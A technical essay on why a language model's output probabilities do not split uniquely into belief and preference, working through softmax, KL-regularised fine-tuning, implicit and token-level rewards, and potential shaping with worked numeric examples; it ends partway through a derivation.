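# Why a language model's output probabilities do not split uniquely into belief and preference

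## Output probabilities, credences and rewards

A language model is a statistical model of text that takes in a passage (the prompt) and assigns a probability to every way the passage could continue. Developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT from these models in two broad phases. They first train the model to predict a huge body of existing text, much of it from the internet, and then train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks score highly. Both phases change the same probabilities, so when a finished model gives an answer a high probability, the number may reflect what the model treats as likely, what its later training favoured, or both.

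An older form of this problem concerns people, who act on both what they believe and what they want, while an observer sees only their actions. An observer can see more of a language model, including the exact probability it gives every word, but these probabilities still do not split uniquely into belief and preference.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the computation step by step. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of processing blocks. At the end it produces one real number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit marks a likelier next token. A function called softmax then converts the logits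 z into probabilities:

p(token k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_i exp(z_i / T)

The exponential makes every value positive and keeps the order of the logits, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Only differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. T is the sampling temperature, which the user can set. At T = 1, a token whose logit is 1.39 above another's is four times as probable. At T = 0.5, it is sixteen times as probable as the other token. As T goes to zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top token, and as T grows, the distribution flattens.

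So a user can change a model's apparent confidence by adjusting the temperature, T, without changing the model itself. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary setting is the one developers used in training, typically T = 1. All numbers below are for T = 1.

To produce text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it might draw "David" and then "Fincher". The probability of a whole output y after prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

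### A prediction of text, or a rule for acting

One reading of π(y|x) is that it forecasts what somebody would write. This reading comes from pretraining, the first phase of training, which penalises the model more the less probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that minimised this penalty perfectly would reproduce the frequencies of the text it learned from.

The other reading comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a language model in these terms. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the effect of the action is to add that token to the text. They note that only the reward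 is missing, so developers have to construct it from data.

The mathematics is the same under both readings, but the second phase of training changes the probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only had pretraining, answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling statute, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

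*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared models tuned on human feedback with their base models. The tuned models predicted text worse in every category tested, including the chat data that most resembled their own training data. When each model continued its own text, the tuned models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models gave theirs well below 0.7. The study used Llama 2 and other models of that period, so the sizes of these differences may not hold for current systems. Still, the results make it hard to interpret a tuned model's π(y|x) as simply a forecast of text.

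### Reward, temperature and the reference model

A reward r(x,y) is a number that says how much an output y is favoured after a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The simplest way to turn rewards into behaviour is a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each output with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward:

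π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y) / β) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x,y′) / β)

Here β is again a temperature, which sets how strongly differences in reward affect the probabilities. The formula is the softmax with rewards in place of logits, so the form of the output layer does not show whether its scores measure how plausible an answer is or how desirable it is. Any distribution can be written as a Boltzmann policy by using its log-probabilities as the rewards.

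Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already had its pretraining. If developers fine-tuned for reward alone, the best possible policy would be useless as a language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that it would put all its probability on the single output with the highest reward (or share it among several that tie), and that a reward which captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent this. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref:

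maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

E is the average over outputs drawn from the tuned model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the same outputs of the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. This change is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by at least β times that divergence.

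Different training recipes use different models as the reference. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the model that has learned to follow instructions from example answers but has not yet had any reward training. The method in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) instead uses whichever earlier checkpoint generated the training data, so there is no separate reference model.

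Korbak and colleagues interpret the procedure as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes the reference model as providing a "distributional prior over reasonable responses". This vocabulary is natural but can mislead, because "prior" suggests a belief, while here it refers to a distribution over pieces of text.

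### Two things called belief

A prior over outputs, q(y|x), is a probability distribution over the texts y that could follow the prompt x. It serves as the belief part when someone divides a policy into belief and preference. A credence, p(θ|x), is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the world is in state θ, such as a patient having a certain disease, given the information in the prompt.

Suppose a prompt contains a patient's notes and ends with "The patient has condition C: Yes or No?" If the model has a credence that the patient is ill, the obvious proposal is that it equals the probability of the token "Yes". Keeling and Street find fault with this rule and two repairs. The probability of "Yes" alone is too low, because the model can also affirm with "yes", "sure" or "absolutely". Adding up all the affirmative tokens still leaves some probability on irrelevant words, so affirmations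 and denials don't sum to 1. Rescaling the two groups to sum to 1 ignores answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question. There is no obvious rule for combining a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. The output probabilities can also shift when the questioner rewords the question without changing its meaning.

Even if a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", its output probabilities can differ from its credences. Wagner and Abend (2025) explain why in *Express Your Doubts*. Suppose a model is asked whether a patient is ill, and its credence that the patient is ill is 0.6. If the prompt reads like an ordinary medical record, the probability of "Yes" should follow what people write in such records, which depends on what they consider worth recording. (Language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably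 because people rarely mention that a yellow banana is yellow.) If the prompt reads like a test question, a model with the same credence will be right most often by answering "Yes" with probability 1.

Wagner and Abend treat the output as a mixture over a speaker's possible aims. In their account, the probability of "Yes" matches the actual chance of illness only if the speaker's estimate is correct and the speaker picks words in proportion to that estimate. Picking words this way is odd for someone trying to be accurate. Suppose the prompt leaves the aim open, with half the weight on "name the likelier answer" and half on "answer in proportion to your credence". A credence of 0.6 then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

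They advise asking the model to state a probability, since then even a speaker who cares only about accuracy has reason to give the true estimate. This removes one distortion, but the stated probability is also an output of the same policy. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that fine-tuning may teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

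Keeling and Street think it is plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. They distinguish the mentalist view, on which a credence is a real internal state that causes behaviour together with preferences, from the behaviourist view, on which it is a quantity that a theorist derives from a coherent pattern of choices. A mentalist can hold that there is a true split between belief and preference even if outputs never reveal it. If the choices fit several splits, a behaviourist has nothing else to decide between them.

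### A model that answers Yes with probability 0.8

The example from here on is a tuned model that reads the patient's notes and answers Yes with probability 0.8 and No with probability 0.2. How much of the 0.8 is belief, and how much is a trained leaning towards Yes?

The model says Yes with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Many pairs of a belief part and a preference part reproduce this policy. The belief part could be 0.8, with training adding no leaning towards either answer. It could be 0.5, with training multiplying the odds of Yes by 4. Or it could be 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, with training pushing the model towards No by multiplying those odds by 4/9. All three pairs give exactly 0.8, and the same arithmetic works for any belief part strictly between 0 and 1. The belief part here is a prior over outputs, so anyone who chose one of these pairs would still have to show that its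 prior matched a credence about the patient.

The answer matters because it determines what has gone wrong when the model errs. Suppose only half of the patients with notes like these are ill. A model with a credence of 0.8 has a false belief, and the remedy is better evidence or better medical training. A model with a credence of 0.5 and a leaning towards "Yes" has an accurate belief but a bad incentive, perhaps because the people who scored its answers disliked missed diagnoses, and more medical data won't fix that. Similarly, Yamin and colleagues note that a medical agent that fails to ask follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis or may prefer not to bother the patient. Whether an answer is honest also depends on this division. A speaker who says "Yes" with a credence of 0.8 is sincere, even if mistaken, but one who says it with a credence of 0.3 because "Yes" earned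 reward may be dishonest. Calibration (being right 80% of the time when one claims 80% confidence) doesn't show which division is correct, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, as Keeling and Street report from earlier work.

### Why more samples do not help

More data would not show which split in the example is correct, because the splits all give the same output probabilities. It would only improve the estimate of those probabilities. If the model answers Yes eight times out of ten, the true probability of Yes could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. Ten thousand tries would narrow it to within about 0.01, and the model's log-probabilities would give it exactly, but the splits would all fit that exact value too. A policy is underdetermined in this sense when more than one split fits all the data that the policy could ever produce.

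Adding prompts does not by itself separate belief from preference. If the leaning may differ from prompt to prompt, each new prompt adds an unknown as well as a probability. In their tests of current models, Yamin and colleagues let the agent's preferences depend on the action and the state of the world, but not on the prompt. Without that restriction, they note, one can explain any behaviour by a preference for doing whatever the agent did after that prompt, with no beliefs involved. Bryan Wilder, one of Yamin's co-authors, argues more broadly in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, and that some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe has to come from outside.

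Such a restriction or standard is an assumption that cannot be inferred from the model's answers. Other kinds of information might instead favor one split. For example, if a developer's records showed that the model gave Yes a probability of 0.5 just before the last stage of training, that would be a reason to prefer the second split, but only for someone who already accepts that the earlier model's probabilities count as beliefs.

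## Any distribution is optimal for its own log-probability

One way to split the 0.8 and 0.2 of the medical example is to put everything into the preference part. The belief part then makes Yes and No equally likely, and a reward for each answer explains the whole difference between them. Such a reward exists for every model and every prompt, and it is the logarithm of the answer's probability. The same is true of nearly any probability distribution, so the existence of this reward is weak evidence about what a model has learned from its training text. Several papers on training language models build on this fact, and some treat it as a finding about what the model has learned.

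### The derivation

Suppose an agent can pick any distribution π over outputs after a prompt x. It wants a high average reward, but it also gets a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. The usual measure of spread is the entropy, H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x), which is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all outputs are equally likely. With β as the weight of the bonus, the agent's problem is to

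maximise J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) + β H(π)

To solve it, take the Boltzmann policy for the reward r, call it π*, and write Z(x) for the sum in its denominator. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log π*(y|x) + β log Z(x). Putting this in place of r in the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the only optimal choice is π = π*.

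The argument also runs backwards. Start with any distribution π that gives every output some probability, and define the reward as

r(x,y) = β log π(y|x) + c(x)

where c(x) is any number that is the same for all outputs after that prompt. Then exp(r/β) equals π(y|x) times exp(c(x)/β). The second factor is common to all outputs, so it drops out on dividing by the sum, and the Boltzmann policy for this reward is π itself. At a given β no other kind of reward will do, since the rearranged formula above holds for every reward that has π as its optimum.

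The entropy bonus is the KL penalty of fine-tuning with a reference model that gives all N possible outputs the same probability, because H(π) equals log N minus the KL divergence of π from that uniform distribution. In the Yes/No case, this is the earlier split with a belief part of 0.5. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that training on human preferences without a reference model is equivalent to reinforcement learning with this entropy bonus.

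### What the probabilities leave free

With β = 1 and c(x) = 0, the reward is log 0.8 = −0.223 for Yes and log 0.2 = −1.609 for No. The difference is 1.386, which is log 4, the log of the odds. The policy's average reward is 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609) = −0.500 and its entropy is 0.500, so J = 0. Raising the probability of Yes to 0.9 would increase the average reward to −0.362 but reduce the entropy to 0.325, lowering J to −0.037. Always saying Yes would lower J further, to −0.223, because the entropy would be zero.

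The constant c(x) can take any value. Adding 1.609 to both rewards makes them 1.386 and 0, and adding 100 instead would also leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the difference between the rewards is meaningful, not the sign or size of either one. Because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, the probabilities don't determine whether a Yes about one patient has a higher reward than a Yes about another.

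β is free too. At β = 0.1 the same policy implies a gap of 0.139, and at β = 10 it implies a gap of 13.86. A probability of 0.8 can't distinguish a strong preference that the agent follows noisily from a slight one that it follows closely. What the policy fixes is the ratio r/β, up to the constant.

The result fails when β = 0. Without a bonus for spread, an agent has reason to mix two answers only if they earn exactly the same reward, so an observer who assumed β = 0 would conclude from probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that the agent is indifferent between the answers. The inferred preference for Yes therefore depends on an assumption about why the agent randomises.

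The derivation also requires every output to have a nonzero probability. An exponential is always positive, so no finite reward can give an output a probability of exactly zero. As an output's probability approaches zero, its reward falls without limit (at one in a million, with β = 1, it is −13.8), and at zero the formula gives minus infinity. One can accept that value or remove the output from the set of options and assign it no reward. A language model meets the condition because a softmax over finite logits never produces an exact zero, but sampling programs that discard unlikely tokens violate it.

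### A weather forecast and a die

The derivation applies to any probability distribution, including those that involve no training, language or choice. A forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.8 is the optimal policy for a reward of −0.223 for rain and −1.609 for a dry day. A fair die is optimal for a reward of −1.792 on every face. If the die is loaded so that a six comes up half the time and each other face a tenth of the time, the reward for a six is 1.609 higher than for any other face, even though the die has no preference for sixes.

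Rewriting π as the reward β log π + c(x) only changes the notation. Anyone who knows one can compute the other, apart from the free constant, so the reward adds no information to the probabilities. To be evidence of a preference, the reward would have to predict something the probabilities don't, such as how the answers would change if they had different consequences. A loaded die shows no such change, since it lands on six just as often regardless of whether its owner has bet on six.

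An agent that traded reward against entropy would produce these probabilities, and so would a forecaster with no preferences. The formula therefore can't establish whether a language model has preferences. The same caution applies when researchers interpret a model's single-token choices in experiments as economic preferences.

### Rewards for single tokens

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives a more elaborate version of the reward formula for this case. Here s is the text so far (the state), a is the next token and s′ is the state after adding it. Because s and a fully determine s′, and the text only gets longer, the states form a tree in which exactly one route leads to each state.

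Rewards now belong to single tokens, r(s,a). A token can be a good choice because it earns reward itself or because it opens the way to good continuations. The soft Q-value, Q(s,a), counts both. It is the reward for adding token a plus all the later reward and entropy bonus that the best policy would collect. The soft value, V(s), is the corresponding total before the next token is chosen. Three equations connect them:

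V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a) / β)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V is zero once the text has ended. The first equation is a softened maximum: when β is close to zero, V(s) is just the largest Q-value, and at higher β a state gets extra credit for offering several good options. The third is the soft Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next. (Rafailov and colleagues add a term for the reference model to the reward, but the argument works the same way without it.)

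The second equation is the softmax again, with Q-values where a language model has logits. So one can simply declare the logits z(s,a) to be the Q-values and solve the Bellman equation for the reward:

r(s,a) = z(s,a) − β log Σ_a′ exp(z(s′,a′) / β)

The reward for a token is its logit minus the soft value of the next state, which is computed from the next step's logits. For the final token, that soft value is zero. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, but warn that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

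### Moving reward between tokens

On whole outputs the reward had one free constant per prompt. On tokens it has one per state. Adding a number k(s) to all the logits that follow a given text changes no probability, but it raises V(s) by k(s), and the formula then returns a different reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + k(s) − k(s′)

For example, adding 10 to all the logits after a particular prefix lowers the reward for the token that leads into the prefix by 10 and raises the reward for every token that can follow it by 10. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this potential shaping. The new reward is r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ can be any function of the state (here it is −k). Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping does not change the optimal policy.

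Suppose every output has two tokens, first A or B and then C or D. The total rewards are 2 for AC, 0 for AD, 1 for BC and 1 for BD, and β = 1. The exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83, so the probabilities of the four outputs are about 0.534, 0.072, 0.197 and 0.197. The policy starts with A about 61% of the time and follows it with C about 88% of the time.

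Suppose first that the agent receives all the reward at the second token. The soft value after A is log(e² + 1) = 2.127, and after B it is log(e + e) = 1.693. The rewards average 1 after either token, but the value after A is higher because the agent can then favour the output worth 2. The difference of 0.434 gives A odds of about 1.54 to 1, which correspond to the 61% probability.

Now suppose the agent gets 1 for writing A, and then +1 for C or −1 for D. The soft value after A drops to log(e + 1/e) = 1.127, but the agent has already earned 1, so choosing A is still worth 2.127 and the policy doesn't change. A third schedule, which rewards each token with its own log-probability, also gives the same policy.

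| Token | All reward at the end | 1 for A at once | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −0.500 |
| C after A | 2 | 1 | −0.127 |
| D after A | 0 | −1 | −2.127 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.933 |
| C after B | 1 | 1 | −0.693 |
| D after B | 1 | 1 | −0.693 |

A therefore has no unique reward of its own. Its reward is 0, 1 or −0.500, depending on the schedule. The total rewards for whole outputs differ only by a constant. They are identical in the first two schedules and all lower by about 2.63 in the third. Whatever shaping adds at one step, it subtracts at the next, so over a complete text only the amount at the prompt remains, which is the constant c(x) from before.

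Asking people which of two complete answers they prefer wouldn't determine the schedule either. In the standard model of such comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' total rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions that differ only by potential shaping give the same preference probabilities if both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end.

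The log-probability schedule can still be informative when something outside the model has shaped the probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and computed a reward for each token from the tuned model's log-probabilities relative to its reference model. They then took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The rewards changed mainly at the altered words. Rafailov and colleagues present only a handful of such examples and call for larger studies. The same algebra would give token rewards for an untrained network too, but human judgements had gone into this model's training, so it's reasonable to read its rewards as a trace of those judgements.

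### Reading pretrained logits as a reward

*Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal proof of the general result that a language model "can be seen as an optimal soft Q-function under some reward". The proof sets the Q-values equal to the logits, then defines the reward as whatever makes the Bellman equation true. The result is weak because no step depends on the model having been trained, so it holds equally well for a network with random weights.

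Their method uses the algebra to write the training objective, but it doesn't rely on the reward that the proposition finds in the logits. They estimate how good each reasoning step is by searching over many continuations and checking the final answers against known solutions, and they train the model to match these estimates. After three rounds, Llama3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 74.6% to 80.6%.

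Other papers take the reward in the logits more literally and call it an endogenous reward, meaning one that comes from inside the model. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the idea to *Generalist Reward Models* (Yi-Chen Li and colleagues, 2025), and describes that paper's thesis as the claim that sufficiently capable models implicitly encode reward functions. In the formal sense, incapable models do too. The interesting claim would be that the reward in a capable model's logits reflects something worth wanting, such as true or well-reasoned answers.

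One argument for that claim uses inverse reinforcement learning (working out an agent's reward from its behaviour). Suppose that the people who wrote the training text chose their words as Boltzmann agents, with some reward for good writing. A model that reproduced their word frequencies would then have log-probabilities equal to their reward divided by the temperature, up to potential shaping. The mathematics is sound, since fitting a softmax to text is the same calculation whether we call its inputs logits or Q-values. But the premise about the writers is an assumption. People also write a sentence because they believe it, because their topic is popular or because everyone else phrases it that way, and all of these reasons affect the frequencies. The recovered "reward" therefore still mixes the writers' beliefs with their aims.

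Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, concede much of this. They assume that a base model's logits are soft Q-values, and they complain that the resulting reward measures how likely a piece of reasoning is and not whether it is sound. Their formula for it is

r̃(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ V(s′)

where α is the temperature and γ is a discount factor that shrinks the value of later steps. For a given set of logits, this returns exactly one reward.

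### Where the uniqueness comes from

Rafailov and colleagues prove a lemma that rewards and soft Q-functions match one to one when text only grows. Like a formula that gives one answer, the lemma is easy to misread as showing that the model has only one reward. To prove it, they suppose that two different rewards give the same Q-function, and consider the last place in the text where the rewards differ. Everything after that place is the same under both rewards, so the soft value of the next state is too. The Q-values at that place must then differ by as much as the rewards do, which contradicts the supposition. In the other direction, the Bellman equation gives a reward for every Q-function.

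The lemma is correct, but it starts from a Q-function, and a policy doesn't determine one because it leaves the offset k(s) unknown. Using the raw logits as the Q-function supplies an offset, but the usual training loss depends only on probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one offset over another. Two models could assign identical probabilities to every text and still have different "unique" rewards.

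To get a single reward, one has to choose the temperature, the discount factor, the value at the end of the text and the offset at every state, and each choice affects the result. If the logits are the Q-values from the first column of the table, the reward for A is 0 with no discounting. With γ = 0.95, the setting that Chen and colleagues use, it becomes 2.127 − 0.95 × 2.127, or about 0.11, although the model's outputs are the same. If the offset V(s) is zero everywhere, each token's reward is its log-probability, while a different offset puts all the reward on the last token.

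*Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes two of these choices at once. It treats a fine-tuned model's logits as Q-values and assumes that intermediate rewards are zero. From this it derives that the summed log-probability of a partial text equals the Q-value of its latest token minus the value of the prompt. The two assumptions are compatible only if each logit equals the soft value of the logits that follow it, and ordinary training doesn't require that. The paper also adds a training term that pushes V(s) up on demonstrated solutions. Adding the same number to all the logits can lower this term without limit and without changing any probability. The term still affects the model in practice, because gradient descent raises the logits of the more likely tokens most and so sharpens the distribution.

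In *LC-ERD* the arbitrary part eventually drops out. Chen and colleagues add a shaping term to their recovered reward, with a potential equal to V(s) minus a penalty. The penalty is for diverging from a consensus, which they build from those of the model's own sampled solutions that pass a check at the end. When they combine the two formulas, V cancels and the reward becomes

α log π(a|s) + β [KL(s) − γ KL(s′)]

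where KL(s) is the divergence from the consensus at state s, and β is now the weight of the penalty. So after all the decomposition, what remains of the reward in the logits is the log-probability.

They report that the full method raised Qwen2.5-72B from 46.2% to 65.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 53.9% for a plain endogenous reward. Without the potential, the score was 58.4%. Pure potential shaping wouldn't change which policy is optimal, so the benefit probably comes from something else, perhaps faster learning or the way this potential changes with the policy. The check on final results also adds information that the model's distribution doesn't contain. These results aren't evidence that the logits held a unique reward to begin with.

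### What happens when a model optimises its own log-probability

If log-probability measured a model's preferences, training the model to increase it should not make the model worse. Wang and colleagues analyze what happens when developers use log-probability as the reward without an entropy bonus. As with any reward that has no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring option, so it always writes the likeliest token.

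In the medical example, maximizing the average reward means always answering Yes, which raises it from −0.500 to −0.223. Maximization recovers the original policy, which said Yes 80% of the time, only if the objective includes an entropy bonus with the same weight as the reward. Halving the bonus's weight gives odds of 16 to 1, or a Yes probability of 0.94, the same as sampling from the original policy at temperature 0.5. Both changes strengthen the policy's existing leaning toward Yes without adding information about the patient.

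Wang and colleagues call the effect in writing tasks triviality bias, because the most likely tokens tend to be stock phrases and the text becomes more repetitive and formulaic. To measure how well the reward tracks quality, they had a panel of language models pick out the best sentences in 10,000 generated texts. These sentences scored slightly worse than the ordinary ones under the plain log-probability reward, averaging −1.11 compared with −1.08.

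Their correction brings in a second model. They take a generalist model, π_b, fine-tune it on good writing to get a specialist, π_s, and reward each token with

log π_s + k (1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s / π_b)

The last factor is large for tokens that the fine-tuning made more probable. The factor before it shrinks towards zero as π_s approaches 1, so a token that was nearly certain anyway gains almost nothing, and k and λ set the strength of the two effects. With k = λ = 1, a token whose probability goes from 0.8 to 0.9 gets −0.105 + 0.1 × 0.118 = −0.094, and one that goes from 0.1 to 0.3 gets −1.204 + 0.7 × 1.099 = −0.435. The first token still scores higher, but its lead has shrunk from 1.10 to 0.34. With the corrected reward, the panel's favourite sentences averaged −0.80, compared with −0.93 for the rest.

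The table gives some of their results, all for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct except the last row. The first two rows are writing benchmarks, which other language models graded. The last row is the average over six mathematics benchmarks for a related model, Qwen2.5-7B-Math.

| Test | After fine-tuning | Plain log-probability reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
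| Literature and arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |

The plain reward improved most scores, although it lowered the score on one test of creative continuation from 85.8 to 84.7. Its gain in mathematics was larger than the further gain from the correction. A likely reason is that a model's most probable answer to a mathematics problem is right more often than a random draw from its answers, so sharpening the distribution helps. If so, the log-probability is useful there as a rough measure of whether an answer is true, which is closer to a belief than to a preference.

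The training also used human-chosen material, since each group of generated texts that the method compared included a reference text from the dataset. Removing that text lowered the long-form score only from 86.3 to 85.7. Removing the log π_s term and keeping only the weighted comparison between the two models lowered it to 76.2, well below its level before reinforcement learning.

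## Any policy can be factored against any reference model

A reward equal to the log-probability counts the whole of the medical example's 0.8 as preference, because its reference model makes every output equally likely. The algebra also works for any other reference model, including the kind developers normally fine-tune against, which has already been trained on a lot of text. Each reference produces a different reward, and so a different account of what the model favours.

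### The optimum and its inverse

Let q(y|x) be the reference. It can be any distribution over outputs, including one that has nothing to do with how the model was made. For one prompt, the fine-tuning objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π ‖ q)

To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by its exponentiated reward and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

π_r(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y q(y|x) exp(r(x,y) / β)

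Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / q(y|x)) + β log Z(x). When this replaces r in the objective, log q appears once with each sign and cancels, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

As with the entropy bonus, which is the case of a uniform q, it follows that π_r is the only optimum.

Now start from the other end. Take any policy π and any q that gives every output some probability, and define

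r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / q(y|x) ) + c(x)

Then q exp(r/β) equals π exp(c(x)/β). Summing over outputs gives Z(x) = exp(c(x)/β), and dividing by it leaves π. So π is the optimal policy for this reward and reference. With c(x) = 0, the formula is the implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio of policy to reference. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves the same converse but cautions that a model's implicit reward changes as training changes the model, so the identity doesn't show that training maximised any fixed reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers a different kind of generator, also defines an implicit reward for any policy.

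The reference q must have full support, meaning that it gives every output a nonzero probability. If q gives an output probability zero and π does not, the divergence is infinite, and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that the objective is then minus infinity. Language models always have full support, so any two with the same vocabulary can serve as each other's reference, even if one has random weights.

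The inverse describes the model that training produced, which may fall short of the developers' intended optimum. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that the link between policy and intended reward no longer strictly holds once training has constraints such as early stopping. Suppose developers start from a reference model that gives Yes a probability of 0.6, with β = 1 and a reward that favours Yes by 0.981. The optimal probability is 0.8, but they stop training when it reaches 0.7. The implicit reward then favours Yes by only 0.442, less than half the intended difference.

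### Four references for one policy

Taking the logarithm of the optimum gives the whole trade-off in one line:

log q(y|x) + r(x,y)/β = log π(y|x) + a constant for the prompt

The policy determines the sum on the left, but not how that sum divides between log q and the reward term. If we add any function h(x,y) to log q, rescale q to sum to 1, and subtract βh(x,y) from the reward, the policy stays the same. For a policy that answers Yes 80% of the time and No 20% of the time, the reference's log-odds of Yes plus the reward gap between Yes and No divided by β must equal log 4, or about 1.386.

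The table divides the 0.8/0.2 policy against four references at β = 1. The rewards are implicit rewards, so c(x) = 0.

| Reference (Yes, No) | Reference log-odds of Yes | Reward for Yes | Reward for No | Gap, Yes over No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 1.386 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.288 | −0.693 | 0.981 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 2.197 | −0.118 | 0.693 | −0.811 |

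In every row, the second and last columns add up to 1.386. The last row is easy to check by hand: 0.9 × exp(−0.118) is 0.8, and 0.1 × exp(0.693) is 0.2.

With the first two references, the model favours Yes by different amounts, and with the last it favours No. The gap changes sign where the reference probability equals the policy's, 0.8, so we can't tell which answer the model favours without knowing whether the reference probability is above or below 0.8. Changing β can't reverse the sign, because it multiplies every gap by the same positive number.

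With more than two answers, changing the reference can reverse the entire reward ranking. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to Yes, No and Unsure. Against a uniform reference, the rewards rank the answers in that order. Against a reference of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, the ratios of policy to reference are 0.8, 1.5 and 2, so Unsure has the highest reward and Yes the lowest.

Such references are used in practice. *Reward Auditor* (2025), on testing reward models, describes a convention of setting the reference probability to 1 for every output when the reference model is unavailable. These values don't form a probability distribution, but they have the same effect as a uniform reference because they are equal for all outputs. If the true reference in the example gave Yes a probability of 0.6, this convention would raise the apparent preference for Yes from 0.981 to 1.386.

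A reference like the one in the last row can come from a respectable idea too. Liu and colleagues tried using p(x|y), the probability of the prompt given the answer, as the reward in place of the usual ratio. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x|y) = log( p(y|x) / p(y) ) + log p(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so this amounts to using p(y), the probability of the answer before the prompt is known, as the reference. If a model says Yes to 90% of medical questions overall and gives Yes a probability of 0.8 for this patient, then relative to this reference the prompt has moved it towards No. This shift is sensible to measure, but it's hard to see why it should be called a preference for No rather than a response to the patient's notes.

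The reference that needs the least reward is always the policy itself, q = π, which needs none. This is true whatever the developers did to the model, so picking the reference by this rule is not a useful way to avoid the choice.

### Starting from the reward

Everything so far began with a reference and solved for the reward. One can also begin with a reward and solve for the reference:

q(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(−r(x,y)/β) / Σ_y′ π(y′|x) exp(−r(x,y′)/β)

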